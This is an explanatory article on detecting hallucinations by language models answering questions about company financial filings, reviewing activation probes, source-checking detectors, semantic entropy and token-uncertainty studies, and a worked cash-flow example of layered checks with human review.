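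Structured data can reduce the need to search through text, and clear labels prevented most of the errors in the mutual fund answers, but the labels must be right. Chen and colleagues describe FinReflectKG-HalluBench, a 2026 benchmark that turns annual reports into short linked records, such as a company, a measure and its value. When its designers added irrelevant or faulty records to the evidence, most hallucination detectors did worse, and one measure of how well their verdicts matched the truth fell by as much as 84%. Language models acting as judges tended to rely on the records over the text of the filing, which is a serious weakness if software has extracted a figure from the wrong column.

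Running code prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't detect wrong inputs. It will divide €140 million by €400 million correctly even if one of the figures belongs to another year. Supplying the correct formula also helps, but in Tong and colleagues' test Gemini 3.1 Pro still got about a fifth of single figures wrong.

### Signs of an error inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer, its internal activity may contain signs of the error. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using questions about excerpts from real company filings. The main dataset, FinQA, has about 6,100 questions that require a calculation from figures in the text or a table.

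Wang had each model answer a question once, then sampled eight more answers and counted the original as confident if all eight agreed with it. Confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers from Qwen, 14% from Gemma and 5% from Llama. Llama's share was lower because its eight samples seldom all agreed with the original, but about 15% of its confident answers were wrong.

The detector is a simple classifier called a probe. It takes the model's internal numbers at a layer two thirds of the way through, averages them over the tokens of the response, and calculates

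$$m = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the averaged list of numbers, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from answers already marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A low score marks the answer as suspicious. Calculating the score adds almost no computation to running the model.

AUROC, a common measure of such detectors, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On confident FinQA answers, the probe scored 0.77 for Qwen, 0.76 for Gemma and 0.70 for Llama. Signals from the models' output, such as token probabilities or the model's own assessment of its answer, did worse, with the best single signal scoring between 0.55 and 0.62.

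Random guessing is too weak a baseline for judging the probe, however. In a pilot test of 800 questions, a probe trained on a copy of Qwen with random parameters still scored 0.625, even though that copy had learned nothing. The probe must have picked up surface features of the text, so part of each probe's score may not reflect what the model knows.

For a firm, the number of errors found per hour of checking is more useful. Qwen got 30.1% of the FinQA questions wrong. If reviewers check the 20% of its answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious, they find 45% of the errors. For every 1,000 answers, they would check 200 and find about 135 errors and 65 false alarms, leaving about 166 errors among the 800 unchecked answers. Reviewers would find 37% of the errors if they used the model's own verdict to rank the answers, and 20% if they checked at random. For Llama, the probe found 38%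 of the errors, no more than a combination of output signals did.

False alarms are more common when every answer looks confident. Flagging the most suspicious 5% of Qwen's confident answers caught only 17% of the confident errors, though 79% of the flagged answers were wrong. Flagging the most suspicious 30% caught 60% of the errors, but more than half of the flags were false alarms.

### A grader that accepts the wrong scale

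Wang's results depend on a program that marks answers as right or wrong. It allows a difference of 2% and also accepts an answer that matches after multiplication or division by 100 or 1,000. If the answer key lists €47 million as 47, the program also accepts 47,000. That is correct if the model's answer is in thousands of euros, but if it is in millions, the program has accepted a wrong answer of €47 billion.

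Most of these matches are harmless. Between 58% and 61% of the FinQA answers marked right needed rescaling, mainly because the answer key had decimals such as 0.35 and the models wrote percentages such as 35. Apart from these, doubtful matches made up only 0.9% to 1.4% of FinQA answers. When Wang counted all the doubtful matches as errors, the probe's lead over the best output signal stayed about the same or grew. The lenient marking does not undermine the comparison, although a firm would need a stricter check on units.

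Many of the errors are also not hallucinations in the sense of invented figures. Calculation errors made from the right inputs were the largest group, at 38% to 53% of confident errors, and the probe had its biggest advantage on these and on wrong signs. Another 27% to 38% used the wrong figures, such as those for a different item or year, and the probe's advantage on these was smaller. Code could prevent arithmetic slips in the first group, but some answers in that group applied the wrong operation, which code would not correct.

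The probe does worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on another set of questions about financial tables, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually performed worse than the output signals. A bank would need labeled examples for each new kind of work, as well as the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally provide.

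### Checking an answer against a long filing

A firm can instead have a second model compare the answer with the filing. Chen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind. It was best at catching invented regulatory claims and false numbers, missing fewer than 7% of each, but it missed 38.2% of reasoning errors. It did worst on hallucinations written in the style of the original *PHANTOM* benchmark, missing nearly half.

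Answers that departed further from the correct one were often harder to catch. This may be because a changed number in an otherwise faithful sentence directly contradicts the filing, while a long answer with unsupported claims may not contradict anything in it.

The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but a program that flagged every answer would score 89.4%, because 3,654 of the 4,085 test answers were hallucinations. Chen and colleagues do not state a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply that it was about 3%. An accuracy of 80.2% means about 809 mistakes, and the miss rates account for about 796 of them. The remaining 13 or so were false alarms among the 431 faithful answers.

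If 50 of a firm's 1,000 answers were hallucinations, a detector with these miss and false-alarm rates would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the 950 faithful answers. More than four in ten of its warnings would therefore be false.

Even the redesigned detector, which had access to the correct answer, was only about six points more accurate than flagging everything. The comparison by error type is unreliable because the original detector is right on every example involving a false date or period in one table but misses 11.1% of them in another.

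### Detectors that need only the output

Banks often use models whose internal numbers they cannot see, and some questions have no document to check against. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the American bank BNY, tested detectors for this situation. One approach, semantic entropy, asks the model the same question several times, usually ten in this study, and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the score is

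$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose seven answers give the valve maker's operating cash flow as €47 million and three give €64 million. The score is 0.61, which indicates uncertainty. If all ten answers give €64 million, the score is zero and the detector does not flag the answer.

Comparing sampled answers often failed to flag hallucinations because all the samples fell into one group. The share of hallucinated answers for which this happened ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Some of these samples may not have agreed fully, because the software grouped answers by similarity of wording and meaning, and two sentences that differ by a single digit can score as nearly identical.

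Token probabilities sometimes show uncertainty that the grouping misses. Pawar and colleagues combined the model's uncertainty at each token with how much its confidence varied across the ten answers. They also trained classifiers that used both token probabilities and the grouping. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of financial task with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Token uncertainty | Best combined classifier |
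|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on finance and law | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing on any of them. A variant that measures degrees of similarity instead of using fixed groups scored 0.75 on the summaries, but only 0.47 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them.

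Token uncertainty was also unstable. On summaries by GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 0.61 in one run and 0.31 in another, where it usually ranked faithful summaries as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. A bank that chose an alarm threshold using one batch of summaries could therefore do worse than chance on the next. The test had only 171 summaries, and GPT-4.1 labeled which ones contained hallucinations, so its labeling errors also affect these scores.

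Pawar and colleagues also compared detectors at fixed false-alarm rates of 1% to 15%. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught substantially more errors in finance questions and cheques. In the summaries, it caught few more errors and would give reviewers about 95 extra false alarms for every 950 sound summaries.

### The cash flow question, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks for the valve maker's operating cash flow this year and how much it changed. The right answer is €47 million, down 9.6% from €52 million. The firm's system retrieves a page, calculates the change with code, checks the answer against the page and sends it to a reviewer.

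Retrieval should find the cash flow statement in the latest annual report. If it returns only the income statement, a model with good abstention training will probably decline to answer. Abstention is harder if retrieval returns last year's report, which has a cash flow statement with €52 million in its current-year column. Nothing appears to be missing, so the model has little reason to abstain.

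If the model has the right page, the code should calculate the change as (47 − 52)/52, or −9.6%. If the model swaps the two years, the code calculates (52 − 47)/47 and reports growth of 10.6%. The arithmetic is still correct, and a probe trained on similar questions might or might not flag the answer.

A simple source check looks for each reported figure on the page, so it finds both 47 and 52 and approves the swapped answer. The company did not print 9.6% or 10.6%, so the check has to repeat the calculation or flag every calculated figure. A better check also compares each amount with its label and year, which catches the swap. It still approves an answer taken from last year's report, because every figure matches the page the check was given.

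The human reviewer can catch the swap by reading the column headings, unless a long run of correct answers has made them careless. The outdated report is easier to miss, because a reviewer who follows the system's link sees the same page that the source check approved, with the same €52 million on it. The two checks can therefore miss the same error. If each missed 20% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both. To catch the outdated figure, the reviewer has to look at the report's date or find the latest report on the company's website.
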